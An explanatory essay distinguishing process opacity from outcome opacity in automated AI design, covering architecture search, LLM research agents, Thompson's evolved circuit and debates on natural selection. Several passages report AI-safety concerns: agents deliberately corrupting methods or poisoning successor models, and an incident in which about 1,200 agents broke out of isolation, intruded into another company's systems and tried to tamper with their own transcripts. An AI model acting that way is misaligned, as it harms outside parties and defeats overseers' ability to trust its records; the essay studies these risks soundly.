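# Process opacity and outcome opacity when AI is designed automatically

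## What can be opaque when AI is designed automatically?

In automated AI design, a computer program makes choices about an AI system that engineers would otherwise make by hand. The program may choose the architecture (a neural network's processing units and the connections between them), the training algorithm, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network) or a whole training recipe. Any of these, alone or together, counts as a design. The design does not include the network's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training later adjusts.

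In *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2023) trace the automated search for network architectures to the late 1980s. They attribute its popularity to a 2017 paper by Zoph and Le, whose search ran on 800 graphics processors for two weeks. More recently, researchers have used large language models (LLMs) to propose designs.

When a program designs an AI system automatically, people may be unable to tell how the program came to propose the design, and they may be unable to explain why the design works. Either difficulty can occur without the other.

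### The parts of a search

The search space is the set of designs that a search can propose. People fix it in advance, and in doing so they build much human knowledge into the search. According to White and colleagues, common search spaces for architectures range from a few thousand designs to more than 10^20; NAS-Bench-101, a widely used small one, has 423,624. A small space full of hand-picked decisions is quick to search but unlikely to contain anything that would surprise its designers, while a large space of primitive building blocks takes longer to search and may contain something new.

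The proposer generates candidate designs from the space. It can be a random sampler, a rule that mutates earlier candidates, or a language model. The evaluator scores each candidate, usually by training a network with it and measuring the network's accuracy on validation data held out from training. A selection rule then keeps some candidates and drops the rest. If someone logs every candidate with its score, the log is the run record.

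White and colleagues write the whole task as one minimisation inside another:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{val}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}_{train}(w, a)$$

Here *A* is the search space, *a* a design and *w* a set of weights. The right-hand side is the inner problem, ordinary training, which holds the design fixed and finds the weights with the smallest error on the training data. The left-hand side is the outer problem, the search for the design whose trained network has the smallest error on the validation data. A machine solves the inner problem even when engineers design by hand, and in automated design it solves the outer problem too.

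The division into parts does not fit every method. One-shot methods train a single large network that contains every candidate as a subnetwork, so proposing and evaluating candidates merge.

### Three kinds of search, step by step

Random search is the simplest.

1. Draw a design at random from the search space.
2. Train a network with it and score the network on the validation data.
3. Repeat until the budget runs out, then output the design with the best score.

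If random search tries *k* designs, the best one will on average be in the top 100/*k* per cent of the space, which is often good enough. Random search does surprisingly well in carefully engineered spaces, because a large share of the designs are strong, but several groups have found that it does badly in large and varied spaces.

Evolutionary search uses what earlier trials have shown.

1. Draw a starting population of random designs, then train and score them.
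2. Pick parents from the population, favouring high scores.
3. Change each parent at random, for example by swapping one operation for another, and train and score the resulting child.
4. Add the child to the population, remove the oldest or the worst member, and return to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, output the best design in the population.

An LLM research agent is a large language model that uses tools to propose, run and interpret machine-learning experiments. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used a common procedure to compare six such agents on 18 research tasks.

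1. The agent receives a description of the task, a working codebase with its baseline score, and a list of the files it may edit.
2. The language model proposes a change in the light of the results so far.
3. Shared software edits the code, runs the experiment and returns the validation score.
4. The agent repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used up 100 experiments.
5. The framework takes the version with the best validation score and tests it once on data that the agent never saw.

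The rule for selecting a language model's proposed edits can be very simple. Autoresearch, one of the six agents, keeps an edit if it strictly improves the validation score and otherwise discards it. Its average gain was 0.192 on a scale that Zou and colleagues normalised across tasks. The best of the six, which runs a four-stage tree search and keeps a journal of its experiments, reached 0.193, and all six used the same language model. So a person can describe nearly everything about a competitive agent in a sentence or two, except how the language model arrives at its proposals.

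An agent's run record can also be richer than that of a random search. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) describes a scheme that stores, for each experiment, the earlier experiment it grew from, the hypothesis under test, the code, the execution logs and the score. A random sampler has no hypothesis to store. However, we cannot tell from an agent's log whether the recorded hypothesis actually led the model to its proposal.

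### Process opacity and outcome opacity

Process opacity means that people cannot tell how or why the designer proposed a particular design. Outcome opacity means that people cannot explain why the chosen design works or say when it will fail, regardless of how the designer arrived at it.

Process opacity and outcome opacity call for different explanations. A selection explanation gives the reason a candidate won, typically that it scored higher than every other candidate in the run. A mechanism explanation identifies what in the design produces its performance, and under what conditions. Any search with a complete run record automatically provides a selection explanation, but it may not provide a mechanism explanation.

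A selection explanation is also only as useful as the evaluator that scored the designs. The highest of many noisy validation scores tends to overstate how well the winning design performs, which is why Zou and colleagues held back a final test. *ScienceFlow* (2026) cites earlier work on machine-learning agents by Toledo and colleagues, which found that the gap between validation and test performance can send a search in the wrong direction. "It scored highest" may therefore correctly explain why a design was selected but be weak evidence that the design is good.

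"Process opacity" and "outcome opacity" are descriptive labels, not settled terms. Philosophers have drawn several similar distinctions, mostly about training a network rather than searching for a design. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network training-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, how its parameters arose from its training data, and inference-opaque when they cannot say why it predicts a given output from a given input. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, separate learning opacity from prediction opacity along similar lines. Florian Boge draws a related distinction between how-opacity and what-opacity. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, writes that these two sorts of opacity often occur together but are not necessarily connected.

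Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, discusses control in terms of "tracing" and "tracking". Tracing holds when scientists can follow how a result came about, and tracking holds when the result meets the standards their discipline accepts. Tracing is close to the absence of process opacity. Tracking is a looser match for the absence of outcome opacity, because a discipline's standards may not require an explanation. Ratti treats both as matters of degree. Process and outcome opacity can sensibly be treated the same way, because people can explain a design in part, or explain its success on one kind of data and not on another.

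### Opaque to whom, and when

The most frequently cited definition of epistemic opacity comes from Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process and on the person. For example, one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another may find it too trivial to mention.

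Opacity is relative to a person and to a time, and both matter for automated design. A search may be clear to the engineer who holds the run record and opaque to a regulator who does not. A design that nobody can explain this year may have a textbook explanation in ten years, in which case it was opaque but not essentially opaque. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, ties opacity to the decision-maker or responsible agent, who must be able to survey the steps in good time. For a new training recipe, that would be whoever decides whether to use it.

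Some opacity comes only from a lack of access. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists restrictions on access among the sources of opacity. A company that keeps its run record secret makes the process opaque to outsiders, and it could end that opacity by publishing the record. The harder cases are those where people have access to everything and still do not understand it.

Whether a search is opaque under Humphreys's definition depends on which elements of its computation count as "relevant". If all of them counted, the definition could make every search opaque. Humphreys holds that no human can examine every element of the computation behind a simulation, and the same is surely true of a random search that trains 1,000 networks, which involves trillions of multiplications. But to know how a random search arrived at its winner, a person needs the sampling rule, the draws, the scores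 and the comparison between them. The individual multiplications are not relevant to that question. They may be relevant to why the winner performs well, but a person who could check every one of them would still not have an answer.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues against Humphreys that a computation's speed does not make it opaque, since people can inspect it after it has finished. She says someone can follow every line of the computation and still not see how the steps combine to produce the result, or how much each contributes.

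### Which kinds of transparency a known search has

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, each of which can exist without the others.

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Being able to read the code does not suffice; one has to understand how the code as written produces the program's result.
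- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

A well-documented random search has all three kinds of transparency. Its algorithm is the short list of steps above, and its code is brief enough for one person to understand completely. If the engineer has stored the random seed, the version of the data, the hardware details and the scores, anyone can reconstruct the run. Run transparency is the easiest to lose, because people without the seed and the log can know how random search works but not what happened in this particular search.

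None of that knowledge carries over to the winning design. Creel's example is genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by exchanging and mutating pieces of them. People wrote the evolutionary procedure and understand it, but the resulting program is often long, complex and unintuitive, so they may know what class of algorithms it belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself. Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it, and encourages anyone who uses her scheme to specify which they mean. Automated design adds another layer, so the search program, the design it finds, and the network that someone trains with that design may each be transparent or opaque in different ways.

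With an LLM research agent, even the search is only partly transparent. The outer loop is functionally transparent, like that of a random search, but the language model inside it is not. A careful log records the prompts, proposals and scores of a particular run, but not how the model turned a prompt into a proposal internally.

### One design, two designers

In an invented example, an engineer wants a small image classifier and has six settings to choose: the learning rate, the batch size, the number of layers, their width, the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random at each training step) and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). She writes a program that draws 1,000 random combinations, trains a model with each and keeps the best. The 617th combination gives the highest validation accuracy, 91.4 per cent, and has a dropout rate of 0.07.

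She then describes the task to a language model, without showing it the results, and asks for one set of values. By coincidence, it proposes the same values as draw 617. She trains a network with them, using the same data, hardware and random seed, and gets the same network.

Someone who runs a random search over a model's settings can know everything about the search. If a colleague asks why the dropout rate is 0.07 and not 0.10, she can answer that the random number generator produced 0.07 on draw 617 and that no other draw scored higher. That answer is complete, but the colleague can't learn from it whether low dropout is good for this sort of model. Low dropout may help, or it may do nothing and have happened to accompany a good learning rate.

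She knows the prompt, the language model's proposal and perhaps a sentence of justification that came with it. She does not know whether the model repeated a recipe from its training text, generalised from many recipes or produced the numbers in some way that no such description fits. She also does not know whether any justification it gave was related to how it produced the numbers.

She has the same open questions about the design in both cases, including whether the settings will still work on ten times as much data and which of the six matter. To find out, she would vary the settings one or two at a time, retrain and compare, and these experiments would come out the same whichever designer had proposed the starting point. If she found a mechanism explanation for draw 617, it would also explain the language model's design, because the two designs are identical.

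Unlike the language model's single proposal, the random search gives her 999 other scored designs to compare with the winner. She can plot accuracy against learning rate to see whether the winner sits on a broad plateau or a narrow peak, which is a first step towards an explanation. She can also expect the winner to be in about the top 0.1 per cent of the search space. With the language model's proposal, she would have to run the 1,000 trials afterwards to get this information. The log of a search can therefore help with outcome opacity, but as data about designs, not as an account of how the search reached one of them.

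### The four combinations

In the classifier case nobody can explain the outcome. By contrast, people can explain which learning rate works best for fitting a straight line to data by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly moving the weights a little way downhill on the error. The error surface here is a smooth bowl, and one step at learning rate η multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. It follows that a rate of 2/(λmax + λmin) gives the best guaranteed speed, where λmax and λmin are the curvatures in the steepest and shallowest directions, and that the process diverges at any rate above 2/λmax. This is a full mechanism explanation because it covers both why the design works and when it will fail. A random search that scores learning rates by how close the fit gets after a fixed number of steps will tend to settle near 2/(λmax + λmin).

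| | People can explain the outcome | People cannot explain the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Process known** | A random search finds a learning rate for the straight-line fit, close to the value that the formula gives | A random search finds the six settings of the image classifier |
| **Process opaque** | A language model proposes the same learning rate for the straight-line fit | A language model proposes the same six settings |

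All four combinations are possible, so neither kind of opacity implies the other. Real cases fit them less neatly. Evolved circuits and many architectures found by search belong in the top right, with the random search for the classifier settings. Code evolution systems, in which a language model rewrites programs and an outer loop keeps the better ones, belong in the bottom row, and their column depends on the program they produce.

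### The design and its weights

Discussions of opaque AI are usually about trained networks, whose weights nobody can read as a set of reasons. The opacity of a design is a different matter. In Stein and Raidl's account, an architecture defines a family of possible networks that share a structure but differ in their weights, and training picks one member. A design can fit on a page and be clear in every line while the network trained with it is unreadable. This is already normal for architectures that people invented, so automating the search did not create it.

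The relation between training and weights resembles that between a search and the design it selects. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), the procedure for training a deep network is transparent, but the trained network is opaque. Søgaard gives an example that doesn't involve neural networks, a decision tree, which is a nested series of if-else rules that a program derives from data. When the tree has millions of branches, each parameter is still easy to compute from the data, but no one can understand the whole tree well enough to explain why it predicts what it does.

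Stein and Raidl seem to disagree, because they call the training process itself opaque, even to designers with full access to it. The disagreement is mostly about what "process" covers. The rule that updates the weights is simple and public, but the effects of thousands of updates are often surprising. For instance, researchers are still working to explain grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

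The opacity of designs is connected to the opacity of weights because, in the formula of White and colleagues, a design is scored only through the weights *w\*(a)* that training finds for it. An explanation of why a design works will therefore usually have to include something about how training behaves. It need not interpret the individual weights. The analysis of the straight-line fit, for example, predicts when training will diverge without interpreting any of them. Such analyses are scarce for deep networks. Stein and Raidl trace the difficulty to the sensitivity of training to its starting weights and data, and to feedback within the optimisation. They suggest that some of the difficulty may be irreducible, because removing those properties would change how the networks learn. If they are right, designs for deep networks will have some outcome opacity whether a person, a random search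 or a language model proposed them.

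## What do people who warn of inscrutable AI design fear?

People who warn about inscrutable AI design rarely say whether they mean the process or the outcome. Their fears fall into four groups.

- Unexplained success: a design works and nobody can say why.
- Unforeseen failure: a design fails under conditions where nobody expected it to.
- Concealed purpose: the designer builds something into the design that serves an aim people did not set and cannot see.
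- Lost human competence: people stop designing AI systems themselves and lose the skill to judge or repair them.

Unexplained success and unforeseen failure correspond to the two halves of outcome opacity, but a person can worry about one without the other. A scientist may mind not understanding a recipe that never fails, while an engineer may mind only the failures.

### "Alien science"

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises several of these fears at once. Anthropic had copies of its language model, Claude, look for better ways to train a strong AI model with a weak one as its teacher. The company writes that people can still interpret what these agents did and why, but that the agents' ideas could in time become "much harder to verify, or corrupted" in ways that people would struggle to notice. It calls the possible result an "alien science".

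The wording covers both process (what the agents did and why) and outcome (whether an idea is hard to verify). Verifying an idea falls short of explaining it, though, since someone can test a method thoroughly and still not know why it works.

"Corrupted" could describe a result altered accidentally by a bug in the scoring program or deliberately by an agent. Anthropic does not say which it means. It proposes evaluations that the agents cannot tamper with and human inspection of both the results and the methods, which would help in either case.

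### Success that nobody can explain

Van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025), in *From Performance to Understanding*, object only to outcome opacity. They work on optimisation algorithms, which search for good solutions to problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Language models can now write such algorithms from scratch through code evolution. Van Stein and colleagues call the resulting progress "performance-driven and opaque", meaning that researchers seldom learn why a generated algorithm works, which of its components matter or how it fits the structure of the problem.

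Van Stein and colleagues warn that automation without understanding could turn into blind exploration, and they give random search as an example. Random search is about the easiest process to understand, so it would be an odd example if they were worried about process opacity. They also do not complain that the language model itself is mysterious. They criticize algorithms that people invented by hand too, saying that many "nature-inspired" methods have been poorly tested and vaguely specified, and that some cannot even beat random search. Their remedy is explainable benchmarking, which means attributing an algorithm's performance to its parts.

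In *The Industrialization of Research*, Emmanuel Jeannot (2026) fears that machines might produce scientific theories that predict experiments very accurately but that no human can understand. He compares this to chess, where even the strongest grandmasters can't always explain why an engine chooses a move, but people trust the move because the engine wins.

The chess comparison combines the question of how the engine arrived at the move with the question of why the move is good. A grandmaster may work out that a move is strong because it traps a bishop ten turns later, without knowing anything about the engine's computation. Jeannot's description of an incomprehensible theory also mixes process and outcome. He worries that scientists could not argue about the theory, extend it or know when it fails, which concerns the outcome. But he also says that no human derived the theory or fully oversaw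 its checking, which concerns the process.

Jeannot partly accepts the objection that advanced theories have always been beyond most people, who rely on simplified accounts. But he replies that in the past specialists, at least, could follow the reasoning, and that they use this ability to find errors and carry ideas from one field to another.

### Intellectual debt

The law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) had described the fear about outcomes several years earlier in *Intellectual Debt*. People take on intellectual debt when they use an answer that works before they can explain why it works. They may find the explanation later, or they may never find it.

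Zittrain's essay, republished as a book chapter in 2022, compares AI with medicines. He notes that aspirin dates from 1897, but an explanation of how it works followed only in 1995. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, still lists its mechanism as unknown. Drug companies have long found medicines by trying substances on animals and taking the promising ones into human trials. That process can be entirely clear and still provide only a selection explanation (this substance did best in the trials), without a mechanism explanation.

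Zittrain applies the idea to trained networks, not to designs. He writes that people know how Google built its Inception image classifier, but even its builders do not know how it gets a particular image right. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked the same to a person, and the classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. If anyone had known what the classifier relied on, they might have predicted which changes would cause such errors.

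The argument also applies to designs. If nobody understands why a training recipe does well on small models, nobody knows at what size it will stop doing well.

Zittrain also worries that drugs with unknown mechanisms may interact badly with each other, and that the number of tests needed to find the bad interactions grows exponentially with the number of drugs. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs and over a million possible combinations. The same is true of a training recipe that combines twenty unexplained improvements, each tested only on its own.

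Jeannot gives another reason to expect unforeseen failure, this time about the process. If copies of one AI model propose the hypotheses, run the experiments and check the results, they share blind spots, so the checker will tend to miss the proposer's errors. The flawed results may then enter the next model's training data. This is a serious problem, but it isn't really one of opacity, because engineers could know every step of such a pipeline and still have no independent check in it.

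### Technology that worked before anyone could explain it

One answer to these fears is that people have often used technology before anyone could explain why it worked, and were right to do so. Zittrain accepts much of this. He thinks it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works, and that intellectual debt is often worth taking on, especially when little is at stake.

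The history of automated design also offers some support. Researchers proposed the first evolutionary algorithms in the 1960s, and van Stein and colleagues say that decades of work have given the field a firm theoretical foundation. AI developers have also relied heavily on trial and error. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that is right, automated search speeds up what engineers were already doing.

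But explanations can take a long time. People used aspirin for 98 years before anyone explained how it works. The famous examples may also mislead, because a technology that people eventually explained makes a better story than one that remains unexplained.

A more serious difficulty is that a search can produce designs faster than skilled people can explain them. The debt then grows even if people would eventually have explained each design. Anthropic reports a similar problem with code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, and human review had become a bottleneck. Reviewing code is not the same as explaining why a design works, but it takes up the same people's attention.

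AI systems might also do some of the explaining. Jeannot sees this as a form of dependency, in which people need AI both to generate theories and to interpret them. How bad this is presumably depends on whether people can check the explanations.

### Purposes hidden in a design

The history of medicine is less useful for judging the fear that an AI's design serves a hidden purpose. A drug company may have motives for hiding a side effect, but a trial on mice has no aims of its own, whereas an AI system that designs other AI systems might.

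In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They warn that misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals people did not intend, could "poison" the development of their successors. This warning is about the process, since the danger comes from what the designer is trying to do. But the damage would be in the successor, so a person who understood the successor well enough might find it.

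Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with each other, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. They use it as an example of agents escaping their intended environment, and do not give a case of one AI system poisoning another. The incident also matters for run records because an agent, unlike a random sampler, might edit its own log. An engineer who relies on that log needs to know that the agent has not edited it.

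In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a related scenario in which today's rare cases of misalignment compound as models build their successors, becoming "more frequent but less understood". This concerns both process and outcome, because the misalignment compounds during development and people fail to understand the resulting models. It could happen without any model deliberately hiding anything. The fear is also at least as much about trained models as about designs, because a misaligned model could come from an architecture and training recipe that people can easily read.

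*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. The report's main concern is that automated research would probably produce fewer outputs that people can read, and that competition would leave people less time to read them. Several participants also suggested that AI agents could turn automated research towards their own goals, an idea the report presents as more speculative than the rest.

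That warning is mostly about process, although the unreadable outputs could include designs. Toner and colleagues think that people could, in principle, oversee AI systems' work closely. If so, some of the opacity they predict would come from haste, and a company could reduce it by slowing down. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, also warns about process, but in stronger words. It says that humans may have "little to no oversight" of automated AI research.

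### People who can no longer judge

Jeannot's fear about competence starts with doctoral students. They learn habits from their supervisors that nobody can fully write down, including a feel for when to trust a result. If an AI system can do in hours what takes a student three years, a university has a reason to hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Output rises at first, but later there are fewer trained scientists, and eventually too few people who know enough to correct the AI systems.

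Chan and colleagues say much the same about AI research itself, where people could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems as they become less involved.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a few remarks by employees that hint at this. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another remark describes days when everything breaks and the employee does not understand why. These are anecdotes, and the article also contains contrary evidence. Many of the company's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as code written by people, and the company judges code partly by whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. Engineers may therefore be losing practice while the code remains readable.

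This fear is more about people than about the process or outcome. But opacity is relative to a person, so when people lose skills, both the process and the outcome can become opaque to them even if neither has changed. For example, a design that is explained in a textbook becomes opaque again once nobody can understand the textbook.

### The substitution test

When a warning mixes process and outcome, a thought experiment can help to separate them. A reader can imagine that a different designer had produced the same design. If the worry remains, it was about the design; otherwise it was about the designer. The test also works in reverse, by imagining that the same designer had produced a different design.

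The worry in the "alien science" passage, that some ideas will be hard to verify, is about outcome opacity. One of Anthropic's agents might propose a new training method that scores well although nobody can explain why. Experts would have exactly as much trouble verifying the same method if a random search over programs had found it.

The worry about corruption covers both accidental bugs and deliberate sabotage. If a bug in the scoring program let a bad method win, the same bug would have affected a random search, so replacing the agent with one doesn't remove the worry. Replacing the agent does remove the grounds for suspecting that it put something harmful into the method on purpose, because a random search has no purposes. Any harmful line would still be there, though, and would do the same damage.

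In the reverse case, the same agent proposes the learning rate for fitting a straight line. Anyone can check that value against the formula, so verification is no longer a problem, although the agent is as opaque as before. An engineer might still wonder about the agent's motives, but it could hide very little in one number with a known effect.

The test compares designers on a single design, so it cannot show whether language models produce inexplicable designs more often than random searches do. The answer can also depend on which substitute one imagines. For example, the worry that humans will lose competence remains if a random search replaces the language model, because people are still not doing the designing, but it disappears if a human engineer does the work instead.

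## Why does a fully known search leave its result unexplained?

The fact that a design scored highest explains why the search selected it, but not why it works. Philosophers of biology have worked for four decades on a similar question, whether natural selection can explain why an animal has the traits it has.

### What natural selection explains

Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that natural selection may explain why a population of giraffes consists of long-necked animals, but not why any one giraffe has a long neck. He compared selection to a rule that admits children to a room only if they can read at a certain level. The rule explains why every child in the room reads that well, but not why one of them, Sam, does, because Sam could already read that well when he arrived.

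Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, puts Sober's question more carefully: does selection explain why a particular organism has a trait, rather than that same organism lacking it? Sober answers that it does not. If selection had favoured short necks for the last thousand generations, some other giraffe would have been born instead of this long-necked one, so this one would not have had a short neck.

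Karen Neander objected that Sober treated selection as a sieve, which only removes things. Complex traits need many mutations. When selection multiplies the carriers of one useful mutation, the next is more likely to arise in an animal that already has the first. On her view, selection therefore helps explain how a trait came into existence, as well as why it spread. Helgeson agrees that the sieve is a bad picture of selection but does not think Sober's argument relies on it.

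The two sides may be answering different questions. In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng writes that Neander's side wants to explain the whole fact that an animal has a trait, while Sober's side wants to explain only the contrast between having it and lacking it. Cheng considers both questions reasonable but thinks Sober's answer is false as a general rule. One of Cheng's counterexamples is horizontal gene transfer, in which an organism receives genes from an organism other than its parent.

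### From animals to designs

Random search acts only as a sieve, because the scores don't influence later draws. The engineer's program would have proposed the settings in draw 617 whatever the evaluator rewarded. In evolutionary search, the scores determine which designs become parents, so Neander's point applies, and selection helps explain why the search produced the winning design at all.

Sober's argument depends on what counts as the same organism, and Helgeson shows that Sober's opponents need to answer that question too. The question is often easy to answer for designs. Two lists of six settings are the same design if the numbers match, so draw 617 with a dropout rate of 0.10 would be a different design, which makes Sober's answer true almost by definition.

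When a research agent edits a program for a week, however, most people would call it the same program throughout, just as they regard a person as the same before and after a week of training. In that case, the evaluator does explain why the program contains a certain line, because the agent would have discarded the edit that added it if the score had not gone up. This resembles Cheng's case of an organism that picks up a gene during its life.

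Sober and Neander disagree about whether selection explains why an animal has a long neck, but neither offers a mechanism explanation. How a long neck helps a giraffe is a separate question, which a biologist would answer by studying how giraffes feed, drink and fight.

Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* is more useful here. He describes a toy that contains balls of several sizes, with holes that let only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so there is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small ones, because their size let them through. A run record lists what the search selected but may not show which properties it was selected for. In the engineer's search, low dropout may be like the balls' colour, a feature of the selected design that played no part in its selection.

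Engineers usually test which parts of a design matter by removing one at a time and checking whether the score falls. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, finds a flaw in Sober's argument that also affects this method. Sober assumes that selection can explain an organism's trait only if different selection would have given that same organism the alternative trait. Birch imagines a traveller who is stuck in London because there are leaves on the line and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Removing either obstacle alone would not get him to Paris, so a test that removes one at a time would count both as irrelevant.

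If two parts of a network do the same job, an engineer who removed either one would see no change and might conclude that neither mattered. Birch prefers a procedure by Michael Strevens, in which one begins with a plausible story where a different result occurs and then works out which events would have to change to produce the actual one. For a design, that would mean starting from a similar one that performs badly and finding the set of changes that turns it into the winner.

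### A circuit that evolved on a chip

The best-known example of a simple search with a baffling result comes from electronics. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

He used a 10 × 10 corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit a computer can reconfigure, which had 64 × 64 cells. The task would have been trivial with a clock to time the waves, but he allowed no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought it could not be done that way. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

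The search was an ordinary genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search.

1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string sets the functions and connections of all 100 cells.
2. Load each string onto the real chip and play it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. Score it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation. Produce the other 49 from parents picked by rank, often by joining parts of two parents, and flip 2.7 bits per string on average.
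4. Return to step 2, for 5,000 generations.

The run took two to three weeks and needed no work from Thompson, who was busy with another project. He had put more work into the evaluator. An earlier version checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between digital 0 and 1, and it failed because small improvements did not raise the score.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best of them produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, the waveforms would have looked "utterly absurd to a digital designer", because the cells' voltages varied continuously and no longer switched between 0 and 1 as a logic gate's do. The last unwanted spikes vanished at around generation 4,100, after which the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

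The search tried roughly 250,000 of the 2^1800 (about 10^542) possible strings. A random search of that size would have had practically no chance of finding this one. Neander's point is therefore strong here. Selection explains a good deal about how the circuit came to exist, though nothing about how it measures time.

### The cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that fixed randomly chosen cells at a constant value and kept them fixed if performance did not suffer. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Several of those 32 had no path of connections through which they could affect the output. When he fixed one of them, whose own output was not connected to anything, the circuit almost stopped working. He suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

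The test also had trouble with effects that add up. Fixing any single cell in one corner made too little difference for the program to detect, but fixing all of them clearly harmed the circuit. In those cases he had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

Thompson also tested the circuit at temperatures outside the range in which it had evolved, warming the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooling it by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit had worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that occurred during the run, but its output began to flicker at 43 °C and at 23.5 °C. This did not surprise him, because the circuit could keep time only by using the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. He could therefore explain this kind of failure without knowing how the circuit worked.

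When he moved the circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. A different member of the final population scored almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

Researchers later analysed the circuit in much more detail and found that it responds to the length of each pulse, the part of the wave when the input is high. A pulse lasts half a millisecond for the slow tone and a twentieth of a millisecond for the fast one. Within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, the internal loops settle into a fixed state and stay there until it ends. Yet the output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the end. Something in the chip must therefore register the length of the pulse while the circuit is inactive.

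The researchers ruled out slow heating and brief, undetected circulating signals. They could not reproduce the behaviour in a simulation or in a copy built from separate chips. Their best guess was that an unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

They did explain most of the rest. One part of the circuit begins to oscillate after each pulse, in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and two other parts turn that difference into a steady output. The mysterious cells lie on or next to the wires between these parts and fine-tune the delays. Although the timing mechanism at the centre remained unknown, this partial explanation was enough to show that the circuit is very unlikely to develop faults after running for a long time, because every pulse resets it.

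The run record helped because it let the researchers go back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all, whose behaviour was simpler. After each pulse, this ancestor oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length.

### An architecture that evolved in software

The circuit was an extreme case, because the search could use any physical property of the chip. A neural architecture runs as software, so it depends much less on the physical details of its hardware. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, described an evolutionary search whose best result, AmoebaNet-A, was one of the first evolved architectures to outperform those designed by people.

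People had fixed most of the network in advance. It was a stack of repeated modules called cells. There were two types, normal cells, which keep the image at the same size, and reduction cells, which shrink it. The search could change only the inside of the cells. Each cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and performs five steps. Each step applies an operation to each of two earlier results and adds the outputs. The operations include convolutions, which apply a small learned filter across the image, and pooling, which replaces each patch of the image with its average or maximum.

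The search kept a population of 100 architectures. In each round the program drew 25 of them at random and took the most accurate as the parent. It made one small random change to one of the parent's two cell types, usually replacing an operation or changing its input. It trained the child briefly on a set of small images, added it to the population and removed the oldest member. After 20,000 architectures, which took 450 graphics processors about a week, Real and colleagues retrained the best candidates at a larger size and chose the winner. A scaled-up version correctly classified 83.9 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, which equalled or beat every published result at the time. Later classifiers have passed 90 per cent.

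The normal cell of AmoebaNet-A is small enough to draw on half a page. It contains four convolutions, four pooling operations and two connections that pass data on unchanged. The search record shows only that a mutation gave one convolution a 5 × 5 filter and that the mutated network's descendants did well in random samples of 25 models. It doesn't explain why a 5 × 5 filter worked there when the other convolutions use 3 × 3.

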